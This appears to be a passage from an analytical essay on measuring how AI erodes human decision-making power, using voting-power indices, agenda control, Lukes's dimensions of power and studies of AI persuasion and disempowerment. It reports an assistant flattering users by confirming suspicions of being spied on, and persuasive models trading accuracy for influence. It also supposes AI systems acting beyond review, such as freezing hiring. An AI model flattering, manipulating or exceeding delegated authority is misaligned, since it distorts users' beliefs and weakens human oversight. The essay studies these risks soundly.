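
### Do people vote at random?

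These results depend heavily on the assumption that councillors vote as if tossing coins, which real councillors don't do. Suppose the enlarged council has five humans and an AI pair. The pair is never decisive if the five humans always agree, but it decides every vote if they are permanently divided three against two, because whichever side it joins wins. The figure of 0.625 is an average over situations in which the pair's power ranges from none to total.

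Gelman and colleagues tested the assumption of random voting on elections in the United States and Europe and rejected it. If a million people voted at random, the result would almost always fall between 49.9% and 50.1%, and real elections are seldom that close. Under random voting, the chance that one vote is decisive shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, so a hundred times as many voters would cut the chance to a tenth. In the election data, the chance shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of voters, so the same increase would cut it to about a hundredth. Approval and rejection were also not equally likely, as the assumption requires, in the recorded online votes of Germany's Pirate Party, whose members could delegate their votes to one another. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) replaces that assumption with approval rates fitted to the record,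 and one of the resulting measures came close to the power that members with many delegated votes had in practice.

The economist Max Albert went further in 2003 and called the whole approach measurement without theory. *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*, by Felsenthal, Machover and Leech, replied to him. The main defence of such measures is that they describe the rules, not the particular people voting under them. Napel accepts that they may help little in predicting a particular vote, but thinks they can identify who gains and loses from a change of rules. This seems right, and it limits what the council calculation can establish. The calculation is a good argument against giving two seats to AI systems when nobody knows what future councils will disagree about, but it is weak evidence about how much influence the present councillors have lost. To measure that, we would need to know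 how they and the AI systems actually vote.

Another criticism is that voters can decide a result together without any one of them being decisive. When a budget passes by five votes to none, for example, no single councillor could have changed the result. *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2024) proposes a measure that also gives credit for contributions short of full decisiveness. According to *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, this measure explains why members of a permanent minority have less power than others even if every vote has the same weight. If AI systems reliably sided with one group of humans, the rest could become such a minority while keeping all their votes.

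### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (RAND, April 2026) uses some of the same ideas to track humanity's influence over time. Its model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

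Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. On the original council, any three councillors form a minimal coalition, so there are ten, all entirely human. If AI systems take over two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one is entirely human. If the council instead adds two seats for AI systems, minimal coalitions have four members, and 5 of the 35 are entirely human.

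Boudreaux describes three ways of losing agency. In the model, these are the pathways called human disenfranchisement (fewer people decide), AI enfranchisement (AI systems join the deciding groups) and AI agenda control (AI systems shape the options).

The pathways affect the metrics differently. If the council abolished two of its human seats, the smallest deciding group would shrink from three people to two, and each of the three remaining councillors would gain power, with their Banzhaf probability rising to 0.5. Adding AI members changes the composition of the coalitions. Agenda control doesn't change the coalitions in the final vote, so to detect it, researchers would have to include the drafting stage in the decision they were modelling.

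In the model, the process ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the point of irreversibility and suggest monitoring how close a society is to it. But human institutions can meet the same condition without having lost anything to AI. A jury that must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit has just one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and a dictatorship has just one, the dictator. The number of minimal coalitions can therefore be a warning sign only if we also know who is in them and whether people outside them could change the rules.

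Counting only the minimal coalitions each voter belongs to can also make a more powerful voter look less powerful. Napel gives the example of five voters with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, where 51 are needed to win. The voter with 20 votes belongs to two minimal coalitions and each voter with 15 belongs to three, but the Banzhaf measure gives the voter with 20 votes 5/16 and each voter with 15 only 3/16. The problem does not arise on a council where every member has one vote, but it could in companies or international bodies.

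Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track the make-up of their coalitions over the years, test whether they could restore human decision-making, and consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. They also want evaluations of new AI systems to cover the systems' effect on human decision-making, and Boudreaux told RAND in June 2026 that he and Moon were developing "agency audits" for this purpose. A human-presence rule would have to be fairly strict to have any effect. In both versions of the council with AI members, two AI votes are never a majority, so every decisive coalition already includes a human, and a rule requiring one human would permit every loss of influence described so far.

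### Advice that members always follow

These measures all start from a list of members and their votes. Suppose that no AI system has a seat, but two of the five councillors always vote as the same AI adviser recommends. Calculated from the membership list, each councillor is decisive with probability 0.375 and the adviser has no power. But the adviser controls two votes, so its actual probability of being decisive is 0.75, the same as if it held both seats. The three independent councillors have 0.25 each, and the two followers have zero. If a third councillor starts following the adviser, it decides every budget, even though all ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans.

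This is the same problem as Dahl's satellite. We can easily correct the calculation by counting the adviser as the holder of the votes it controls, but it is hard to establish that it controls them. Two councillors who agree with every recommendation on the merits would produce the same voting record as two who approve them all without reading the budget. The two pairs differ in how they would have voted if the adviser had recommended something else, or nothing, and *M* requires that comparison.

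Councillors who follow every recommendation may still be able to reject one, and assuming otherwise commits what Morriss calls the exercise fallacy, which equates power with its use. They still have the power that the formal measure attributes to them if they could read the budget, form a view and vote against the adviser next year. But if nobody on the council can evaluate a budget without the adviser, the measure describes little more than their formal right to vote.

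Many cases will lie between these two, because disagreeing with the adviser takes time and resources. Baldwin complains that writers on power neglect its costs, although Dahl's *Who Governs?* drew attention to the economist John Harsanyi's work on them. A councillor who could defeat the AI draft with an evening's work has more power than one who would need two months and a team of accountants, even if both would succeed.

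### Anticipated reactions

People also adapt to one another before anyone acts. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in 1937 as the rule of anticipated reactions. An official who expects the council to reject a cut to libraries may never propose one. The councillors have then influenced the budget without doing anything. Dahl's original measure misses this influence because it compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A does not. In 1976, following work by his former student Jack Nagel, Dahl changed his definition so that A's preferences, and not only A's actions, could change B's behaviour.

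The revised definition is better suited to a council with AI members. Councillors who know how the AI pair will vote may drop amendments they expect to lose, and the pair then influences budgets without casting an opposing vote. Whether an AI system has preferences in Dahl's sense is debatable, but it can influence budgets in this way as long as its votes are predictable.

Anticipation also makes it harder to interpret one of Boudreaux's suggested warning signs, how often humans override an AI recommendation. Suppose the councillors amended twenty items in the drafting system's first budget and none in its fifth. They may have stopped checking, or the system may have learned from the first four years what they would reject. In the second case, they are shaping the draft more than before, even though they amend nothing. If the councillors changed their minds about libraries, the next draft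 would change in the second case but not in the first.

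## Who decides which questions come up for decision?

A record of a council's votes leaves out the second dimension of power because it omits the questions that never reached a vote. Bachrach and Baratz made this objection to Dahl's New Haven study in 1962, but they did not want to return to Hunter's surveys of local leaders either. In a retrospective on *Two Faces of Power*, Clarence Stone (2006) notes that they offered a third approach that was neither elitist nor pluralist.

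### Nondecisions

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes nondecision-making as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A nondecision occurs when any of these stops a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. A council that debates a rent freeze and rejects it has made a decision, and so has one that votes to postpone the debate. It is a nondecision when tenants want a freeze but never ask for one because they know it is hopeless.

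The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider used the phrase "mobilisation of bias" for the values, rules and power relations that make some grievances much easier to raise than others. Nobody has to apply them on purpose. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of "Springdale", a small American town where the school administrators had serious complaints but kept them to themselves. The town had strong rural values, few of its leaders were professionals, and by tradition it settled every issue by unanimous vote. The unanimity rule helped to keep people quiet, even though it formally gave each voter a veto.

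### Clean air in Gary and East Chicago

The best-known attempt to study a nondecision is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which examines why many American cities failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. Lukes describes it in detail. Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally bad air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

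Crenson's explanation was that Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, US Steel, which had built the city. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its pollution law. In Gary, US Steel's reputation for power kept people from raising the issue for years, though the company did almost nothing. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then take no position, so there was never a fight. When the threat of state or federal action forced the issue, US Steel still influenced the law's contents without openly intervening. This is another example of the rule of anticipated reactions, here favouring a company.

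The two cities differed in more than one way, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry said nothing about it. Strong political parties usually held the issue back too, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party few specific favours to hand out. Local leaders who were concerned with attracting business tended to ignore dirty air.

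Crenson relied on reputations for power, which Dahl had criticised Hunter for doing. The criticism has less force against Crenson because, although a reputation may be poor evidence that a company wins decisions, it can deter people from raising an issue whether or not it is deserved.

A more serious doubt is whether Gary's residents wanted clean air enough to risk their jobs for it. Lukes thinks we can safely assume that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that cleaner air would not put them out of work. Gary depended on a single steel company, so its residents may well have feared that it would. If so, some of their silence was a considered choice, although US Steel's position in the city made that choice hard.

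### Can anyone observe what did not happen?

Pluralists replied that researchers cannot study things that do not happen. Nelson Polsby pointed out that every event has infinitely many alternatives, so researchers have to choose which non-events matter. The method Dahl used in New Haven can find goals that residents openly pursued, but if researchers choose other goals, their own politics may determine the results. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, we cannot tell whether power has stopped them or the theory is wrong.

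Lukes answers that an exercise of power can be real even if it is hard to prove, which is true but does not help anyone find one. Bachrach and Baratz give a more useful reply. They accept that a nondecision is invisible, but say that researchers can observe the grievance and the obstacles in its way. An interviewer could have asked the Springdale administrators what they wanted and why they had not asked for it. The residents would then be choosing the issue, as Polsby requires, even though they had not pursued it in public.

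Comparing similar places partly answers Wolfinger. If Crenson had been wrong that people in steel towns wanted cleaner air, East Chicago should not have acted either. Documents can help when someone has deliberately blocked an issue. In a later study of Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz described how the mayor and business leaders used appointments and task forces to keep Black residents' demands from becoming a political threat. Lukes found this study superficial because it covered only deliberate decisions and missed the effects of leaders' inaction and of institutions.

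*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the concept confuses covert control with a general mobilisation of bias. The difference matters for AI because the two leave different evidence. If the city's finance director secretly instructs the drafting system never to propose selling the municipal golf course, that is covert control, and a copy of the instructions would reveal it. If the system never proposes the sale because it learned from thirty years of budgets that kept the golf course, there is no instruction to find, and researchers would have to compare its drafts with budgets written by someone else.

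### How an agenda can decide a vote

Agenda control is easier to test by experiment than most forms of power. In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the number and types of aircraft in its fleet. *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975) sets out their theory that a group's choice depends heavily on how the agenda groups the options. They used the theory to design the club's agenda, and the club chose the fleet they wanted.

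Plott and Levine followed this with several series of laboratory experiments. They paid committee members according to which option their committee chose, so they knew what each member wanted, and they varied the agenda. Committees with the same preferences made different choices under different agendas. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they conclude that within a range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not know how wide that range was.

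A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the city's five councillors have to choose between a libraries budget, a roads budget and a parks budget, and rank them as follows:

| Councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Libraries | Roads | Parks |
| Two | Roads | Parks | Libraries |
| One | Parks | Libraries | Roads |

In a five-member council, the libraries budget beats the roads budget by three votes to two, roads beats parks by four to one, and parks beats libraries by three to two. If the council votes on two budgets and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore pick the result, even though every councillor votes freely at each stage.

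Two things limit this power. A budget that would beat each of the others head to head wins in any order of this kind. Councillors can also vote strategically, choosing a budget they like less because it has a better chance in the final vote. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, strategic voting weakens an agenda setter less than many theorists believed. They had concluded that it greatly reduces the setter's power, but they had considered only one type of agenda, and the setter has more influence when the theory includes the other types that real legislatures use.

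Rules about who may make proposals also affect what a committee decides. *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) compared committees under simple majority rule with committees under closed rules, which restrict members' freedom to propose alternatives. In every case, the "core" predicted the committee's choice fairly well. The core is, roughly, the set of options that no group able to change the result would want to replace. Since the rules determine which groups can change the result, a new rule can produce a new outcome even if everyone's wishes stay the same.

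### When AI writes the options

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a situation close to that of the council with an AI drafting system. A local bureau or committee proposes a level of spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law usually fixes, such as last year's budget or zero.

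Suppose two councillors want to spend less than £100 million, one wants exactly £100 million, and two want more. Each prefers the budget closest to their own figure. If the fallback is £80 million, the middle councillor and the two who want more will accept anything between £80 million and £120 million, so a drafter who wants a big budget can get almost £120 million. The drafter gains power as the fallback gets worse for these councillors. With a fallback of zero, the drafter could get almost £200 million.

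Suppose the system now offers three budgets, of £115 million, £117 million and £119 million. The councillors debate them and choose £115 million. Three of the five would have preferred £100 million, but it was not on the list. The list has not changed any councillor's chance of casting the deciding vote. The system may have produced it without aiming for a large budget, by assuming that spending would keep growing as it had in the past.

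This pathway is "AI agenda control" in RAND's model, and it can begin well before anyone drafts a budget. If an AI system sorts residents' complaints and has no category for damp, it may file damp flats under general maintenance, and the councillors will never learn that damp is the most common problem in public housing. If another system ranks two hundred proposals from residents and the councillors have time to read only ten, it has in effect rejected the other 190.

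Bachrach and Baratz might not call this power. They reserve the word for cases where someone complies for fear of a sanction, and a drafting system doesn't threaten anybody. Their term "authority" fits better. On their account, people defer to authority because they believe someone could give good reasons for what it tells them. If nobody could, the authority is "false". Councillors who accept a shortlist presumably assume someone could justify leaving out the other options. They can test this by asking why a particular option is missing and checking the answer against the city's accounts.

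AI can also weaken agenda control. Finance officials used to write the council's options, and a second budget may have taken them weeks. A councillor with her own AI system could have a full alternative the same day. Whether councillors have lost power over the agenda therefore depends more on whether they can put an alternative to a vote than on who writes the first draft.

AI also changes what researchers can find out. Nobody could rerun the 1950s in Gary without US Steel, but a city can rerun its drafting system with different instructions and see which options appear. This would narrow down which options the councillors had missed, though it would not show whether they would have adopted them. But comparing similar places could become harder. If every city in the region buys the same system, the same options may be missing everywhere, leaving researchers without a contrasting city, as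 East Chicago was for Gary.

### Is pre-emptive power new?

In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue that AI has created a kind of power beyond the three dimensions. They define pre-emptive power as influence that works by anticipating likely events and shaping outcomes in advance. An AI system that finds patterns in data, forecasts events and recommends a response has what they call anticipatory influence. This becomes pre-emptive power once the system can act on its forecasts, alone or in close coordination with people. By the time anyone makes a visible decision, the system has already ruled out many possible futures.

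Tumin and Edelmann think the older theories assume that human institutions create the conditions for decisions, and that these conditions change at roughly human speed. Their paper is conceptual and has no data to test this claim, so their case for a new kind of power rests on examples. Many of these examples show familiar kinds of power. An AI system that flags high-risk patients on a doctor's screen, or ranks the cases in an investigator's queue, controls an agenda. If the drafting system leaves out a library cut because it predicts that the council would reject it, that is another example of an anticipated reaction.

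Systems that act on their own forecasts are a harder case. Suppose an AI system predicts in April that the city will overspend and stops the libraries from hiring. By the time the councillors discuss the budget in November, two branches have closed for lack of staff. The council can still see and debate the closures, but the system has changed the facts that councillors have to deal with. Even so, this looks like an ordinary delegated decision, since a finance director with the same authority could also have frozen hiring in April. The council may not have realised how much authority it was giving away.

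An AI system can make thousands of such decisions before anyone reviews one. This speed and scale are new, and they could make the loss of power larger and harder to notice, but the kind of loss is the same. A council should therefore monitor what its systems do between meetings as well as what they present to it.

### What a city could log

To find out who controls its agenda, a city could start by keeping a log of every option its systems generate, including discarded ones, and which options councillors see. Suppose the drafting system produced forty budgets, twenty-two of which kept all the libraries open, but all three on the shortlist closed some. The log would show this, even though the voting record would not. The city could also keep the original text of complaints and regularly compare a random sample with the summary councillors receive.

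The log would also need to record the choices that shaped the options. Tumin and Edelmann suggest asking who set the system's objectives, who chose its data, who set the thresholds for alerts and interventions, and who designed the means of overriding it. The answers would help distinguish covert control from unintended bias.

A log can't contain options that the system never generated. To find some of these missing options, the city could ask residents' groups, opposition councillors or a different AI system to draft budgets without seeing the official ones. Polsby's worry about outsiders choosing the issues would still apply, but less strongly if people affected by the budget wrote the alternatives.

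Finally, the city could record who may add an option, by what deadline, and how often anyone does. If councillors rarely add a budget, they may be content with the three they get, or they may have concluded, like the school administrators in Springdale, that there is no point. The city could find out more by asking a councillor to add one, then recording how long it took her to get the figures she needed and whether her budget appeared on the ballot beside the other three.

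## Can people lose power by having their beliefs and wants shaped?

Suppose a councillor never adds a budget to the official shortlist because her AI adviser has convinced her, over several years, that no other budget would be sensible. She would truthfully tell an interviewer that she had no complaint, and Bachrach and Baratz would have to conclude that nobody had used power over her. Lukes reports that they argued in a later book that an observer who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree. They added that perhaps only a philosopher could tell whether the agreement was genuine.

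### Power that prevents conflict

In the first edition of *Power* (1974), Lukes objected that this rules out manipulated agreement by definition. He argued that the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising, by shaping what people believe and want so that they accept their place. They may accept it because they can imagine no alternative, because they think it natural, or because they believe God ordained it. He called this the third dimension of power. Schools, newspapers and control over information can all have this effect without brainwashing anyone.

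In 1974, Lukes defined the exercise of power as A affecting B in a way that goes against B's interests. Researchers can learn those interests from B's votes or grievances in the first two dimensions of power, but not in the third, where power may have produced the preferences they would use as evidence. Lukes therefore needed a standard that did not depend on what B currently wants. He used B's real interests, meaning what B would choose under "relative autonomy", and in particular independently of A. He insisted that it is up to B, not A, to identify them.

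A claim about the third dimension of power is therefore partly a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Lukes asks anyone making such a claim to give a reason to think that B would have thought or acted differently without A, and to identify how A prevented it. He thinks Crenson's study of air pollution did both, but its case was easier to make because almost no one wants to be poisoned.

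In harder cases, Lukes suggests looking at what people do when control weakens. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci noted that the Church lost many followers when the French Revolution broke its contact with them. In calmer times, researchers can look at whether people take chances to escape their position. Low castes in India often adopted the customs of Brahmins to rise, although the rules forbade it. This is weak evidence that they rejected the hierarchy, because people who climb a hierarchy may accept it and merely want a better place in it. Lukes puts more weight on the Untouchables who converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered them equality. But even mass conversion does not show whether the converts had ever believed in their own inferiority.

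### How Lukes changed his mind

In the 2005 edition, Lukes called his original definition a mistake. Power is a capacity, so people can have it without using it, and they can also use it to advance the interests of others. He had defined only domination, which is one kind of power. He had also written as if each person had a single, consistent set of interests. A believer who refuses life-saving treatment on religious grounds has an interest in staying alive and another in living by her faith, and it is not obvious which is her real interest. Lukes now said that what counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, and that no list of such interests will ever be final.

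He kept the third dimension, however, and defended the Marxist term "false consciousness" by defining it more modestly as the power to mislead people, for example by censoring information, encouraging bad reasoning, or making an arrangement look natural when it could be changed. Misleading is easier to investigate than real interests, because researchers can often check whether a belief is false without deciding what is good for the person who holds it.

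The third edition, Lukes (2021), added chapters on domination and consent and on exploring the third dimension. In a preface that Circus Bazaar published in 2025, Lukes moved further from his first definition, describing power over others as the capacity to secure their compliance, whether this helps them, harms them or does neither. He attributes such power only to agents, meaning people and groups, and not to machines or algorithms. He declines to predict how AI will affect power, except to note that it empowers people with the expertise to use it over those without.

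On this view, the councillor's adviser has no power over her, but the company that trained it might, and so might a finance director who wrote its instructions, even if neither intended it. Lukes gives the example of a drug company that unknowingly sells a dangerous medicine. The company exercises power over its customers if it could have discovered the danger. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. An AI developer that could test whether its model steers people's opinions, but does not, is in the same position as the drug company. Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, also separates those who dominate others knowingly from those who do not realise it, and thinks we should judge them differently.

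### Quiet miners and hidden dissent

The main attempt to find evidence for the third dimension is John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of a coal-mining valley in the Appalachian mountains. A British-owned company had held much of the land since the late nineteenth century. The residents were poor despite the valley's coal, and for long periods they hardly protested. With Lukes's three dimensions in mind, Gaventa traced how this came about over several generations. The company and its local allies won open disputes, and their control of jobs and housing made it risky to start new ones. After enough defeats, many people stopped thinking they could change their situation.

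This study's strength is its history, which provides the mechanism Lukes asks for. A survey in a single year would have found quiet miners but missed the earlier defeats. But the history also supports a simpler explanation. A miner who could lose his job and his house had good reason to keep quiet, whatever he believed. The second dimension would then be enough to explain the silence.

James Scott, a political scientist who studied peasant resistance, thought that most subordinate groups were largely pretending to accept their position. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished two versions of false consciousness. In the thick version, people believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin version, they merely think it inevitable. Scott rejected both for slaves, serfs and Untouchables, who he thought flattered their masters in public and mocked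 them in private, in songs, jokes, rumours and secret religious meetings.

Lukes accepts much of this evidence but not the general conclusion. Scott took most of his cases from openly brutal systems, where people have the most reason to pretend. People may also pretend about some things while sincerely accepting others. Scott acknowledged that observers usually cannot tell from a subordinate group's public behaviour how much of it is sincere.

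This reply is even stronger for AI advice. The councillor does not risk a beating if she ignores the AI, so fear is unlikely to explain why she always agrees with it, if she does. She might still hide her doubts if her party had paid for the system, and an anonymous survey would help detect that.

A survey can miss deprivation, though. Lukes cites a survey that the economist Amartya Sen made well known, conducted in India in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows had considerably worse health and nutrition than widowers, yet only 2.5% of them described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers. The widows seem to have learned to expect very little, and were presumably not hiding a grievance from the interviewer.

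It is less clear that anyone exercised power over people's expectations. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that people often come to want only what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He thought this happens inside a person's mind, and that rulers could not plausibly bring it about on purpose. Lukes answers that power can encourage resignation without anyone planning it. Elster is right that resignation alone does not prove manipulation, but this matters less for measuring disempowerment. If people lower their hopes whenever they lose influence, surveys of satisfaction will miss the loss, whoever caused it.

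### Who decides what people really want?

Polsby warned that if researchers may assign real interests to people, they can accuse anyone who disagrees with them of false consciousness. Colin Hay later complained that the theory treats ordinary people as dupes and academics as the only ones who can see clearly. Lukes replies that any claim that someone has been misled must rely on a standpoint outside that person's present beliefs. Dowding adds that people do not have privileged access to their own reasons, and that others can sometimes explain their behaviour in ways they would not recognise. Both points seem correct, but they show only that an observer could be right about someone else's interests, and any particular observer may still be wrong.

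Lukes's safeguard was to let B decide under conditions of relative autonomy. Ted Benton pointed out that the observer still has to choose those conditions. It is also unclear how we would know that enough of A's influence had gone, or that a third party, C, had not replaced it. And if B had grown up under completely different conditions, B might be a different person, and we could learn little about the original B from that person's wishes.

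Benton's last point leads to the more general objection that every upbringing shapes what people want. People tend to like the food they ate as children, and the philosopher Charles Taylor thinks "domination" would become a useless word if it covered this. He proposes to use it only when the influence conflicts with some desire, purpose or interest that the person has. Followers of Michel Foucault, who held that power forms the people it acts on, would doubt that anyone has purposes that power has not shaped. But Taylor's test requires only that the new want conflict with something else the person cares about, even if power shaped that too.

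One way to find such conflicts is to give people information and options, then ask them again. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who joined development groups and soon stopped valuing traditions of deference. Lukes finds this convincing as long as nobody in the groups was pressuring them. But later endorsement can also be a product of influence. A cult recruit, for example, may be glad a year later to have joined. It therefore matters whether people still endorse the change once they know how it came about and can easily hear the other side.

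### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* was the first large-scale search for something like this in people's everyday use of AI. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, wrote it in January 2026 with two of the researchers behind the original argument for gradual disempowerment. They call people "situationally disempowered" if their beliefs, value judgments or actions in a given situation are distorted.

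Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which would distort their beliefs. It might press them to rank economic needs above nature when they don't really think so, which would distort their value judgment. Or it might draft a public comment for them that fails to express their view, which would distort their action. They use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars after coming to use GPS, does not in itself count as disempowerment.

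A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did after the chat, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls prescriptions and knows more than the patient. That creates potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor does not disempower patients.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild (such as failing to correct a mistaken statistic), moderate or severe (such as confirming a delusion). If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had happened,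 such as a user who came back to express regret.

| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Conversations with moderate or severe potential that the researchers clustered | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 7,883 | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 13,172 | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also vary by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

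The exact figures are uncertain. More than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so many moderate cases could still have been graded as severe, or severe cases as moderate. The measured rates of actual distortion are probably too low, because most people who regret following an AI's advice do not go back and tell it.

In the conversations, Claude often flattered users by confirming what they already suspected, for example that relatives or the government were spying on them. It did this more often than it invented falsehoods, which was rare. It also wrote complete messages for users to send to their partners, and some users later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users had usually asked for these confirmations and messages, and they rarely objected to them.

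To look for a trend, the researchers graded more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Sensitive topics also became more common, but the rates rose within those topics as well. The rise came soon after Anthropic released new models, but it could also reflect a change in who rates conversations or in how much people are willing to confide. It is therefore not good evidence that the models became more disempowering.

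Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those with signs that they had adopted false beliefs. But their ratings were well below average when there were signs that their actions or value judgments had been distorted. Lukes would expect this pattern, because people complain about the problem if they notice it and are otherwise pleased.

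Such approval could affect future models if developers train them on it. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 made little difference to how often replies were disempowering. Ordinary training with such a model may therefore do little to remove the problem.

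### What the study takes from Lukes

Like Lukes, *Who's in Charge?* does not treat satisfaction as proof that nothing is wrong, and it judges some of people's beliefs from the outside. But it avoids most of his trouble with real interests because it judges people by their own values, not by a list of what is good for them. The best evidence is their own regret. Hay could hardly call this condescending, since the users themselves conclude that they went wrong.

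Regret reveals only the distortions that people eventually notice. Someone who still believes the neighbours are spies will not regret the belief, so the researchers have to rely on Opus's judgment that it is false. That is reasonable for claims about surveillance, but there is no similar way to check whether a value judgment is authentic. This may be why the main sample contained no confirmed distortions of value judgments. The method works worst when people have come to want something different and are happy about it, which is the case that worried Lukes most.

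A difference that matters more for power is that Lukes asks how the powerful secure the compliance of others, while the study measures damage to people's judgment, which may or may not give someone else power over them. For example, a user who persuades Claude to confirm a delusion is worse off, but it is hard to name anyone whose wishes that user is now complying with.

### Can AI change people's minds on purpose?

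Researchers cannot tell from conversation logs what users would have believed without the AI, but they can estimate this by running experiments in which they decide at random who talks to it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. The set-up they had optimised most for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. When they contacted participants from one experiment again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

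Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) studied real elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*. Among 2,306 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the effects on opposition voters were closer to 10 points.

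These are large effects for a single conversation, and the models tested are no longer the best available. But the participants had agreed to talk to a persuasive AI and were paying attention to it. Outside an experiment, people can close the chat, and they hear from friends, newspapers and rival AI systems.

### Why a changed opinion is not yet lost power

Suppose the adviser persuades the councillor to close a library by showing her, correctly, that almost nobody uses it. She has changed her mind, but most people would say she had learned something. In 1974, Lukes was torn about whether rational persuasion like this is a form of power, and he saw no way to resolve the question. It looks like power because A causes B to think something new, but B also accepts A's reasons freely, so it may be the reasons, not A, that change B's mind.

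If the adviser misleads her with invented visitor figures, her vote no longer serves her own aims. Even then, one false belief about one library is a small loss, because she keeps her seat and her vote and can change her mind when a librarian shows her the real numbers.

The loss is much greater if someone else can reliably steer her. Suppose the finance director can make her favour closing the library or keeping it open by changing the adviser's instructions. The director then has power over her vote in Dahl's sense, even if she ends up with a sensible opinion this year. The persuasion experiments suggest this is possible to some extent, since the researchers chose which side the AI would argue for. The experiments do not show how many participants would have objected if they had fully understood what had happened.

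### A test with delayed endorsement

A city could study this with residents, since five councillors are too few for an experiment. Suppose 3,000 volunteers help decide whether the city spends a small part of its budget on libraries or roads. They first write down what they care about most in city spending. The researchers then randomly give a third of them an AI adviser instructed to favour libraries, a third an adviser instructed to favour roads, and a third no adviser. Everyone knows that an adviser may be biased, but not in which direction.

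If 60% of the first group vote for libraries, 40% of the second, and 50% of the third, which received no advice, then each adviser has changed the vote by 10 percentage points. Whoever writes the advisers' instructions can move it by 20 points, between 40% and 60%. So far, the experiment measures only persuasion.

The researchers then take the advisers away for three months, after which everybody reads the same balanced briefing on libraries and roads. A random half of each group that had an adviser also learns what the adviser's instructions were and which of its claims were false. All the residents then vote again, and this second vote decides how the city spends the money.

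Suppose the gap between the two groups has fallen from 20 points to 12 among residents who read only the briefing, and to 4 among those who also learned about the instructions. Time and the briefing removed 8 points, and learning how the adviser had steered them removed another 8. The second figure is the best estimate of influence that the residents themselves reject. The remaining 4 points may come from arguments they still find good, or from influence that disclosure cannot undo. Their original statements would help to tell these apart, because a resident who put children's reading first and still votes for roads may have been misled.

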